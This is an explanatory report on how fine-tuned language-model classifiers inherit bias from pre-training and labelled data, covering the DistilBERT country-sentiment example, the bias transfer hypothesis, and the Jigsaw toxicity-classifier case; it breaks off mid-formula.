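# Bias inherited from training data in fine-tuned language models used for binary classification

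## How a language model becomes a yes-or-no classifier

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Companies and researchers use these models to sort texts into two classes, such as toxic or harmless, positive or negative, and recommend or reject. They usually take an existing model and train it a little further on labelled examples of the task, which requires little computation and works well. The finished classifier can inherit biases from both rounds of training, and its answer may then change because of an irrelevant difference in the text, such as a country, a name or a dialect.

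Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes AI models, offers a free sentiment classifier that reads a sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the class "positive". Its model card, or documentation page, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, describes a test in which the publishers gave it the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" with different countries filled in. France scored 0.89 and Afghanistan 0.08, although the sentence contains neither praise nor blame.

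The gap is easier to judge in logits, the scale on which the model adds up evidence. A score p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of those odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For France, the odds are 0.89/0.11, about 8 to 1 in favour of "positive", and the logit is 2.09. For Afghanistan, the odds are 0.08/0.92, or 11.5 to 1 against, and the logit is −2.44. Changing that one word from Afghanistan to France therefore raises the logit by about 4.5 and multiplies the odds by about 93. The same increase would move a score from 0.5, complete indecision, to 0.99.

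The model is old and small, but many people have used it. The tutorial *Hugging Face for Sentiment, Q&A* reproduces a message from Hugging Face's software library, which loads this classifier when a programmer asks for sentiment analysis without naming a model. The linguistics blog post *Annals of AI bias* (Language Log, 2023) reported 3.7 million downloads in the previous month. Microsoft's catalogue entry *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english* lists the model as generally available and repeats the warning about countries.

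### From general text to a score

The classifier descends from BERT, a language model from Google. BERT was first trained on general text with no particular task in view, a stage called pre-training. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to restore them from the words on either side. The text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million). Nobody has to label this text, because the original tokens are the correct answers. But a model guesses the words around "Afghanistan" better if it has learned what sort of words tend to appear near that name, and in an encyclopedia many of those words will concern war.

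DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, with 66 million parameters (adjustable numbers) instead of 110 million. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, copied every second layer of BERT as a starting point and trained the smaller model on the same corpus. They also trained it to match the probabilities that BERT gave to all candidate words, including the unlikely ones. DistilBERT could therefore acquire any associations BERT had through the copied layers and these probabilities, as well as from the shared text.

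Fine-tuning comes next: further training on a smaller set of labelled examples of one task. In the design of Devlin and colleagues, every input begins with a special token, and the model's final list of numbers for that token (768 of them in the standard BERT) serves as a summary of the whole text. The developer adds a classification layer, which holds one row of 768 weights for each class. Multiplying the summary by the two rows and adding up gives two totals, z₊ for "positive" and z₋ for "negative", and a standard formula turns them into a score:

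p = e^z₊ / (e^z₊ + e^z₋) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₊ − z₋))

The logit of the score is z₊ − z₋. Training adjusts all the weights, both the 110 million inherited from pre-training and the 1,536 new ones, to raise the probability of the correct label on each example.

In this design, a country name can affect the score only by changing the summary. The change itself is harmless, and a model that could not distinguish France from Afghanistan would be of little use. It becomes a problem when the classification layer counts part of the difference as sentiment. Because fine-tuning also adjusts the pretrained weights, it is hard to tell from the finished classifier whether the difference came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

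Hugging Face fine-tuned this classifier on SST-2, a set of about 67,000 short texts labelled positive or negative. Training went through the set three times in batches of 32, for about 6,300 updates to the model. The classifier reached 91.3% accuracy on held-out sentences, compared with 92.7% for the full-sized BERT. Neither figure could have revealed the country effect, because an accuracy test counts wrong answers and doesn't compare the model's outputs for the same sentence with different countries in it.

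Turning a score into an answer requires a threshold, chosen by a person, above which the classifier outputs yes. At the usual threshold of 0.5, which is a logit of 0, the classifier labels the French film positive and the Afghan one negative. At 0.9 it labels both negative, though the French film's score is just below the threshold.

Newer classifiers often do without the added layer. A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, writes its answer as text, so a developer can put a question to it and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The Google team behind *ShieldGemma* (2024) fine-tuned such a model on 10,500 examples, most of them synthetic, to answer whether a message breaks a safety policy. Their score, at the settings they used for their benchmark results, is

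score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The full formula also has a setting that sharpens or flattens the scores and another that pulls them towards the middle. *IPO* (2025) uses the same ratio to rank different responses to a prompt.

In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) write the score as a function of the difference between the logits of the two answer words, as with z₊ and z₋ above. A threshold t on the score is then a threshold of ln(t/(1 − t)) on that difference. They use this to shift the threshold of models whose scores are hidden. Some commercial interfaces let a customer add a constant to the logit of a chosen word. For example, subtracting 2.2 from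 the logit of "Yes" makes the model answer "Yes" only when its original score is at least 0.9.

### Four outcomes and three meanings of bias

When a case has a true answer, a two-way decision about it can turn out in four ways.

| | Classifier answers yes | Classifier answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is yes | True positive | False negative |
| Truth is no | False positive | True negative |

A binary classifier has two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly marks positive. For example, a filter that flags 50 of 1,000 harmless comments has a false positive rate of 5%. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses, and the true positive rate is the share it correctly identifies. Lowering the threshold for a positive label reduces false negatives, but it adds false positives or, at best, leaves their number unchanged.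 Formal fairness measures compare such rates between groups of people who share an attribute such as nationality or religion, or between groups of texts by or about them.

The film sentence fits neither row of the table. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) had people relabel SST-2 sentences with "No sentiment" as a third option. Its instructions give "A woman in peril." as an example because it states a fact without evaluating anything. A sentence about where a film was shot does the same. The country test can therefore measure a difference in scores but not an error rate, which requires sentences that really are positive or negative.

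People use the word "bias" for three things that can occur separately. The first is a general lean towards one label, as when a classifier calls 70% of reviews positive though only half are, or a chatbot tends to answer "Yes" whatever the question. This lean acts like a constant added to every logit, and moving the threshold can cancel it. The second is a difference between groups in scores, errors or decisions. The third is an association with a stereotype, as when a model links a nationality with violence. A difference between groups can arise without a stereotype. For example, a filter may do worse on one dialect merely because its training data contained little of it.

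The France and Afghanistan sentences clearly show a difference between groups, in this case texts that mention one country or the other. A general lean toward one label would push both sentences the same way, so it could not cause the gap between them. It is harder to tell whether a stereotype is behind the gap. Hugging Face writes of biased predictions that "target underrepresented populations", which fits this pair but fits the results for other countries less well. Aurélien Géron plotted the score for every country and found a negative result for Germany, while India scored very well, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why does DistilBERT love movies filmed in India, not Iraq?*.

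### Food, locusts and Malay films

Readers of Language Log tested the same classifier on proposals to eat various things. Indian food scored 0.863 positive, while Mark Liberman reported that Cantonese, Tunisian and Polish food all scored between 0.96 and 0.99 negative. The logit falls by about 6.2 from Indian to Polish food, which is more than it falls from France to Afghanistan. Barbecue, which does not name a nationality, scored as negative as Polish food. "Let's go eat babies" scored 0.972 positive. Locusts scored 0.933 negative, but curried locusts scored 0.694 positive.

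People picked these few sentences partly for fun, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often the classifier goes wrong. They do suggest that almost any noun can strongly affect the score of a sentence that expresses no opinion. That weakens the case for reading each low score as prejudice against somebody, but it doesn't make the scores any more accurate. As the post points out, sentiment analysis is supposed to recover the feeling the writer meant to express, and somebody who suggests going out for barbecue is presumably in favour of it.

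Malaya's *Sentiment bias towards countries*, part of the documentation for a Malay-language software toolkit, repeats the film test in Malay on a model with three classes (positive, neutral and negative). France scored 0.043 for positive and Afghanistan 0.170, the reverse of the English order. Sweden scored 0.001 and the Republic of Congo 0.992. Only 27 of the 255 countries and territories scored above 0.5, so the model generally leans away from "positive". Scores also vary widely between countries, with no obvious relation to wealth or reputation. Malaysia scored 0.009 for positive, 0.97 for negative and 0.02 for neutral.

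An earlier edition of Malaya's *Sentiment bias towards countries* used a different model. That model also labelled the Malaysian film negative (0.93), but it labelled the Israeli film neutral (0.90), whereas the later model labelled it negative (0.86). Evidently, a classifier may not use a neutral label even when it has one. These models also differ from the English one in language and training data, so comparing them with it cannot show what went wrong in the English model.

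### Tweets or film reviews

In the comments on Language Log, Jonathan Smith offered one explanation, which was that the training data were tweets that paid online workers had labelled under muddled instructions. Liberman agreed, and thought the use of such workers in developing countries probably explained the good marks for Indian food.

The tweets come from a different dataset. The example Smith quoted, about Britons stripping off at the first bit of sun, appears with the same instructions in *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (Nakov, Ritter and colleagues, 2019), which describes a competition in classifying Twitter messages. SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues built from 11,855 sentences of film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes (*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, 2013). Smith was right about the paid workers,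 whom Socher and colleagues recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Liberman's guess could therefore still be right despite the mix-up, but it would need evidence of who those workers were and how they marked phrases about India, and nobody in the thread had any.

A computer program split the sentences into 215,154 phrases, and three people judged each phrase in isolation, using a slider that started at neutral. For the two-way version, Socher and colleagues dropped the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, which left 6,920 for training. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), the benchmark that popularised SST-2, lists 67,000 training examples, nearly ten times as many, so phrases must account for the surplus. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) includes "talented enough and" and "the emperor 's club any time" among its SST-2 examples,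 both labelled positive. A classifier that learns from such phrases has to find sentiment in two or three words, which may partly explain why a single noun can swing its score.

Film reviews are one possible source of the country effect. If the reviewers mostly mentioned Afghanistan in connection with grim or bad films, fine-tuning could have taught the model that link directly. Géron doubted this. In an exchange that Analytics India Magazine reported, he blamed pre-training and took Germany's low score as a trace of the Second World War, but one country's score is only suggestive. Nils Reimers, a researcher at Hugging Face, blamed the lack of a neutral class, which forces the classifier to assign some sentiment to a neutral statement. This explains why the classifier had to give an answer, but it could have given 0.5 for every country, so something else must have pushed the scores for France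 and Afghanistan in opposite directions.

The model card does not give a cause for the 4.5 units of logit. Pre-training, the film reviews, and the requirement to choose one of two answers could each have contributed. Measuring each contribution would require changing one thing at a time, by fine-tuning a differently pre-trained model on the same reviews, fine-tuning the same model on other examples, or adding a third answer.

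## How much bias survives from pre-training

Upstream bias, often called "intrinsic bias", means biased associations in the pre-trained model. Downstream bias, or "extrinsic bias", means differences between groups in the fine-tuned classifier's scores, errors or decisions. If upstream bias largely determines downstream bias, the remedy is a better pre-trained model, which few developers can afford to make. If it doesn't, developers can do more good by working on their own fine-tuning examples.

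### From word associations to features

The word associations a model learns in pre-training include stereotypes, as Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. When the first word of "He is a doctor" was hidden, BERT gave "He" a probability of 0.615.

Language models learn similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts, and these vectors feed into the sentence representation that the classification layer receives. If a group's name often appears near insults in the pre-training text, a harmless sentence containing that name may have a representation slightly closer to those of insulting sentences. Fine-tuning for toxicity detection finds weights that separate insults from other text, and those weights also respond to the shift caused by the name.

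Let h be the summary and w the difference between the classification layer's two rows of weights. The logit is their dot product, w·h. Changing one word shifts h by Δ, and so shifts the logit by w·Δ. As a hypothetical example, suppose w gives a weight of 6 to a feature that rises with insults, and a group's name raises that feature by 0.25. The name then adds 1.5 to the logit, which raises the score of a comment that would otherwise get 0.20 to 0.53, past a threshold of 0.5. This can happen even if no comment in the fine-tuning data mentions the group.

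Such associations can build up unevenly during pre-training. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested copies of Pythia, a family of open research models, saved at successive points in training. Each test sentence mentioned two people by occupation and contained a pronoun that clearly referred to one of them. The model had to choose "male", "female" or "not specified" as the gender of one of the two people. After about 80,000 training steps, the 6.9-billion-parameter model became significantly more accurate and more confident on questions whose answer was "male" than on those whose answer was "female".

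Stopping at that point would have reduced the gap from 0.73 to 0.05 on the study's measure of distance from the correct answer, and lowered accuracy on a standard test of word prediction by 1.7%. Part of the gap may reflect growing skill, since a model that cannot yet do the task has little chance to do it better for men. Still, a developer who watched only general performance would have missed the change. When the sentence left the gender open, the larger model was also more likely than a version with 160 million parameters to answer "male" or "female", especially "male".

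### The bias transfer hypothesis

Associations learned in pre-training do not necessarily survive fine-tuning. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used the name "bias transfer hypothesis" for the theory that stereotypes from pre-training lead to harmful behaviour on a specific task after fine-tuning. They tested it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pre-trained for longer on more text, to identify a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography without pronouns, and to decide whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages is toxic.

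The upstream measure for occupations was how much more likely the model was to predict "she" than "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse", corrected for how common each pronoun is in general. For toxicity, the model completed sentences about people from 50 groups, and a separate sentiment classifier rated how negative its 20 most likely words were.

Downstream, they divided the true positive rate for "she" biographies by the rate for "he" biographies. For toxicity they compared false positive rates:

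bias for term i = P(flagged | harmless, mentions i) / P(flagged | harmless)

A value of 2 means that the classifier flags harmless comments containing the term twice as often as harmless comments in general. The formula printed in the paper counts toxic comments that the classifier passes as harmless, so it would compare false negative rates. The surrounding text describes false positives, so the version above uses those instead.

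Steed and colleagues then altered the model before fine-tuning and checked whether the finished classifier changed. In some runs they added random noise to the numbers stored for each word. In others they skipped pre-training and started from random weights. They also used an algorithm that finds the directions that carry biased associations and subtracts them, at strengths up to 50 times the normal setting.

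Bias in the fine-tuned classifier changed little even when bias in the pre-trained model changed drastically. In the biographies task, the pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same with and without pre-training, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). Even after de-biasing, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. At the strongest de-biasing setting, the pattern still had a correlation of 0.96 with the original.

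The toxicity results favour the hypothesis somewhat more. Adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly reduced the median bias, and the correlation with the original pattern was only 0.64. The largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. But the comparison without pre-training is between a good classifier and a poor one, since the toxicity classifier reached 94.3% accuracy with pre-training and only 67.4% without it.

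### The regression and its units

In the unaltered model, upstream and downstream bias did go together, with correlations of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. This need not mean that one causes the other. The same culture produced both the pre-training text and the fine-tuning text, and a model could learn the same association from either. To separate the two, Steed and colleagues pooled the results from all their altered models and fitted an equation of this form:

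ln(downstream bias) = β₀ + β₁ × (upstream bias) + β₂ × (skew in the fine-tuning data) + adjustments for the model and the test sentence

For toxicity, the skew was the share of a term's mentions that were in toxic comments. A 10% rise in this share was associated with a 6.3% rise in the false positive rate. A rise of one standard deviation in upstream bias (0.1 on the negativity scale) was associated with a 3.7% rise. These are relative changes, so a false positive rate of 10% would become 10.63% in the first case and 10.37% in the second.

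In the biographies, a 10% rise in an occupation's share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of true positive rates. Reducing the model's upstream lean towards "she" by 0.3 was associated with only a 0.5% rise in that ratio, whereas the hypothesis predicts a fall.

The fine-tuning data clearly matter more in the biographies. For toxicity, the two figures, 3.7% and 6.3%, are closer than the paper's title suggests, and they are in different units. The regression uses the share of toxic mentions as a proportion, so "10%" appears to mean ten percentage points, such as a rise from 20% to 30% of a term's mentions. The size of that change depends on how much the terms differ, so a comparison per standard deviation for both variables would have been fairer. The regression also has thousands of rows, but they reuse the same 28 occupations and 50 terms.

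Steed and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data, which should reduce bias if those data drive it, but the pattern of bias stayed largely the same. After they balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the pattern had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. When they instead deleted comments that mention identity terms, the correlation for the pre-trained model was 0.99 if they deleted only the toxic comments and 0.93 if they deleted all of them. These correlations don't measure the overall size of the bias, which did fall somewhat. A 10% reduction in mentions of a term was associated with a 7.2% lower false positive rate, but the terms with the most false positives largely remained the same.

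Without pre-training, deleting every mention did remove the pattern (correlation 0.09), but a few mentions were enough to bring it back. Either source seems able to produce the bias against these terms without the other. That would explain why removing one source at a time achieves so little, and it means that a weak result from cleaning the pre-trained model does not prove that pre-training contributes nothing. The pre-trained classifier even marked the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest that it had learned this from pejorative uses of the word on the web, and that this could happen even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

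### What fine-tuning leaves untouched

There is a simple mathematical reason why fine-tuning might not correct an association that its examples never touch. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, set it out for a linear classifier, though their experiments concern image models. Such a classifier computes its logit, w·x, directly from the input features x and their weights w, and the function σ turns the logit into a score. For a training example x with the correct label y (0 or 1), the gradient, which tells the training program how to change the weights, is

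(σ(w·x) − y) · x

The bracketed term is a single number, the classifier's error on that example, so each update is a multiple of x. If a feature is 0 in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. For example, if a classifier starts with a weight of 1.5 on some group's name and that name never appears in the fine-tuning data, the classifier will still add 1.5 to the logit whenever the name appears in an input. More generally, fine-tuning preserves the old weights in every direction orthogonal to all the fine-tuning examples. Such directions must exist when there are fewer examples than features.

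The guarantee for linear models does not carry over to language models, which are not linear and whose layers share weights between words. But a word's embedding should stay nearly unchanged when the word is absent from the fine-tuning texts, because those texts provide no training signal to change it. This fits the result of deleting identity terms from the Wikipedia comments, since deletion removes both the harmful examples and any that could have corrected the model.

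In their main experiments, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and pre-trained a model on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned it on other image tasks whose pictures had no squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused errors. The effect was smaller when they retrained all the layers than when they retrained only the last. It also did not grow steadily with the number of pre-training pictures that had squares, so a rare association could transfer about as well as a common one.

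Fine-tuning on data with squares placed at random across the classes removed the bias when all the layers could change, but not when only the last could. Similarly, after pre-training on photographs of faces in which men were mostly old and women mostly young, a model with only its last layer retrained still tended to classify men as old, even though the new photographs had equal numbers of old and young people of each sex.

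Placing the squares at random worked better than balancing the pronouns in the biographies, even though all of RoBERTa's layers could change too. One difference is that a yellow square is a single, separate feature, so placing it at random completely breaks its link with the label. Balancing the biographies equalises the number of "he" and "she" examples but doesn't change their wording. If biographies of female and male surgeons describe their work differently, the classifier can still use those differences.

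### Changing the pre-training text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, varied what a model had learned by changing its pre-training text, a less crude method than using random noise or omitting pre-training. They used a classifier to filter hateful passages out of four collections: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They then continued RoBERTa's pre-training on each collection separately, and fine-tuned each version on the same examples with the same settings to detect hate speech or misinformation. Any consistent difference between the finished classifiers must therefore come from the extra text.

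Feng and colleagues found that training language models on partisan text changed their political answers. They used a questionnaire of 62 political statements, with a social-issues scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small.

Overall performance at detecting hate speech hardly moved. On one of the two hate-speech datasets, the unmodified model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 88.74%, and the four versions scored between 88.34% and 88.78%. Misinformation was less stable, with a drop from 88.80% to 86.01% after right-leaning Reddit text. The differences show up more clearly in performance on hate speech against particular groups, in per cent:

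| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

The left-leaning versions did better on hate speech against Black, LGBTQ+ and Asian people, and the right-leaning versions did better on hate speech against white people. On hate speech against men, only the right-leaning news version did better, and the right-leaning Reddit version did worst of all. These results only partly support Feng and colleagues' statement that the right-leaning versions tended to do better for dominant groups such as men and white people. Most gaps are one or two points, and the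 group figures have no margins of error, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

In misinformation detection, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 93.10% on items from Fox News and 86.08% on items from the *New York Times*. The right-leaning versions had the opposite tendency, which suggests that the gap was not simply due to the Fox items being easier. In one example, both left-leaning versions labeled as true a false item that quoted Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint. In another, both right-leaning versions did the same with a false item that quoted Donald Trump on crime. The unmodified RoBERTa classified both items correctly.

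Feng and colleagues also combined the differently trained models into a "partisan ensemble". Its balanced accuracy was 90.21% on the first hate-speech dataset and 90.88% on misinformation, compared with 88.78% and 88.61% for the best single model. They attribute the improvement to the models' variety of perspectives. But combining models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, so a fair test would also need an ensemble of models with the same leaning.

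These results conflict less with those of Steed and colleagues than they may seem to. Ordinary, non-hateful text in pre-training can change which groups a classifier protects, even when fine-tuning is identical. The effect is small, and a test of overall accuracy can miss it.

### Why upstream scores are poor predictors

It would be convenient to measure bias once, in the pre-trained model, and predict what will happen in every classifier made from it. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with an older technology, static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the sentence. Their upstream measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word w and two sets of words A and B, such as male and female words, it computes

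s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. The test then compares s for two sets of words, such as career words and family words.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately made embeddings more or less biased and trained hundreds of models with them. The tasks were hate speech detection in English and Spanish, and coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) in English. They found no correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the trained models that held across tasks and languages. The choice of embedding method also affected the results. With one common method, the English hate speech detector's precision (the share of tweets it flagged that were hate speech) was 10 points higher for tweets against men than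 for tweets against women, while with another it was 4 points lower.

However, the mismatch could come from the measures. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, pointed out that the upstream test had covered topics like mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test covered occupations. When they repeated the experiment with word lists taken from the downstream data, the correlation between WEAT and downstream bias for coreference rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 to between 0.83 and 0.91. They had also used the new words to make the embeddings more or less biased, which made the two measures more likely to correlate.

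Hate speech detection, which is closer to this report's subject, did not show the same pattern. With matched words, the WEAT correlations for gender and race were between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful, so a classifier has to use more than the associations of single words. Coreference tests of this kind depend much more directly on the link between one occupation and one pronoun.

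The correlation between a model's internal bias and its downstream bias can depend on the text used to measure the internal bias. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned to recognise occupations from biographies. They measured how easily another program could extract a person's gender from the model's internal representations. When measured on the biographies themselves, this accounted for 57% of the variation in one kind of downstream bias (r² = 0.567). For the same models, it accounted for only 2.5% (r² = 0.025) when measured on WinoBias, a set of test sentences about occupations and pronouns. These models had already been fine-tuned, so even the higher figure does not show that a developer could have predicted the bias before fine-tuning.

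Delobelle and colleagues found that upstream bias measures depend heavily on the wording of the test sentences, the words chosen to represent each group, and the part of the model being measured. A low upstream score may therefore mean that the model has little bias or that the test missed it. For the same reason, a weak correlation between upstream and downstream scores shows that upstream scores are poor predictors, but not that no bias passes from pre-training to the classifier.

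### Models adapted by prompts

Many developers now prompt a large model with written instructions, sometimes including a few worked examples, instead of fine-tuning it. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so one would expect more of the upstream bias to survive. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), another Apple study, confirmed this for models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. It measured how much more often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is "he" than when it is "she", using the same WinoBias sentences in two tests. The model first continued the sentence freely, then answered a multiple-choice question.

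Across 40 occupations, the correlation between pre-trained and prompt-adapted biases was at least 0.94 in every model. In tests with questions about other attributes, it was at least 0.98 for age but could be as low as 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The biases remained correlated when the models were told to be fair. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), reported correlations of at least 0.92 whether the prompt asked for fair or biased behaviour.

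Most of these models had already gone through instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, so Sivakumar and colleagues compared two of them with their versions from before that training. The biases before and after had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, so this fine-tuning left the pattern in place, although in Mistral it reduced the average size of the bias from 40.9% to 34.1%.

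Bias can fall substantially even when the correlation is high. If the bias for every occupation fell by half, the correlation would still be exactly 1. Something like this happened in the larger Llama model, where prompting cut the average bias on ambiguous sentences from 38.4% to 17.1%. The smaller Llama model did not improve on ambiguous sentences (46.0% before, 48.7% after), but its bias fell from 27.7% to 7.3% on sentences whose grammar settles the answer. As its authors acknowledge, the study shows only that the two sets of biases are correlated, not what causes this.

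*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) reached an apparently opposite result. It tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. To measure associations, each model was asked to divide 100 points among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. All eight models gave elite surnames more high-status points than common ones, by margins from 6 points in GPT-5.4 Nano, which was not statistically significant, to 62 in Gemini 3.6 Flash. Elite surnames also received more high-status points than rare surnames without that status, so rarity alone does not explain the difference.

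The same models then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared twice, identical except for an elite or a common surname. In five models, the average difference in score was small enough to count as practically zero under a preset limit of 0.10 standard deviations. For Gemini, which had the 62-point association, the difference was −0.01 points. The results for two GPT models were too imprecise to show whether the difference was practically zero, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite names by 0.15 points, or 0.095 standard deviations.

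Association and decision effects had a correlation of only 0.20 across the eight models. This is weak evidence because, with so few models, the 95% range is about −0.59 to 0.79 by the usual approximation. The near-zero differences in the decisions are more convincing, but they cover only invented profiles and one set of prompts. Abdullah X planned repeat runs and an English version but cancelled them when the study went over its budget of a few dollars.

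Differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree. The Apple team asked nearly the same question twice about the same sentences, while Abdullah X asked first where somebody had studied and then how well somebody qualified. A model can encode that a surname is common among the rich without using it to judge an application, just as an embedding can link men with mathematics without linking them with a particular job. The studies also examined different attributes, gender and social class, and used models of different ages.

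The amount of evidence in the input may matter most. Many of the Apple sentences are ambiguous, so the model has little besides the stereotype to go on, and its bias was much smaller when the grammar determined the answer. The Chilean profiles contained four kinds of relevant evidence, usually with explicit weights for combining them. Removing the weights did not produce a reliable advantage for elite names, but the profiles still contained the evidence. If so, inherited associations should affect a classifier less when it receives a full job application than when it receives a short, neutral sentence. The sentence about a film shot in France or Afghanistan is an extreme case, because it contains almost nothing except the country's name that could change the score.

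## What skewed examples in the fine-tuning data teach

Steed and colleagues found in a regression that the make-up of the fine-tuning data explained more of a classifier's bias than the pre-trained model did. Fine-tuning data can teach a bias even when every label is correct, because the mix of texts the developers collected also affects what the classifier learns. If most of the collected comments that mention a group are insults, the classifier learns to treat the group's name as evidence of an insult.

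### The word "gay" on Wikipedia

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) describes such a case at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Dixon, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or harmless. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

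Bayes' rule turns these frequencies into the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic. It also needs the overall share of toxic comments, which was 9.6% in the test set drawn from the same data:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576

On these figures, about 640 of the training comments contain "gay", of which roughly 370 are toxic and 270 harmless.

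A classifier that used only the overall share of toxic comments would give every comment a logit of ln(0.096/0.904), or −2.24. The word "gay" alone raises the logit to ln(0.576/0.424), or 0.31. This increase of 2.55 multiplies the odds by about 13 and takes the score past a threshold of 0.5. The rest of the comment would have to lower the logit by 2.55 to cancel this, and "I am a … man" contains little that would do so.

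The same calculation for other terms gives very different results:

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% | +2.55 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | +2.16 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | +1.77 |
| Muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | +0.81 |
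| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% | +0.28 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | −0.12 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | −0.44 |

The figures for the rarer terms are rough because they come from few comments (about 38 for "heterosexual") and heavily rounded frequencies. Still, the differences are large, and they reflect how people on those pages used each word.

These figures treat each word as the only evidence. When a comment also contains an obvious insult, the insult accounts for much of the toxicity, and a model that weighs all the words together can give "gay" less weight. Dixon and colleagues' networks could use context in this way, but they over-generalised. Dixon and colleagues concluded that the data contained too few examples to produce an error signal that would force the networks to use context, so they tried adding harmless texts that contain the terms. Toxic comments also tended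 to be short, which may have made errors on short, harmless sentences more likely.

### Why training takes the shortcut

The link between "gay" and toxicity is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data even though the word is not a reason for the label. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, treats such a link the same way as a real one, because in a linear classifier each update depends only on the example's features and the classifier's error.

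Suppose the classifier has so far learned only that 9.6% of comments are toxic, so it scores every comment 0.096. Each toxic comment containing "gay" then pushes the word's weight up by 0.904, while each harmless one pushes it down by only 0.096, because the score is already close to the correct value of 0. With 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments, the upward pushes total about 334 units and the downward pushes about 26. If nothing else changed, the weight would rise until these comments had an average score of 0.58, where the two totals balance.

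In practice, the classifier learns other words at the same time. Once it recognises the insults, its errors on the toxic comments shrink, and the harmless comments that contain "gay" should start to lower the word's weight. How far it falls depends on how many of these harmless comments there are and whether the model fits them another way, such as by memorising them.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out the early stage for a small neural network. They proved that a spurious feature's contribution to the output at first grows approximately in proportion to

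t × s² × (n₁ − n₂) / n

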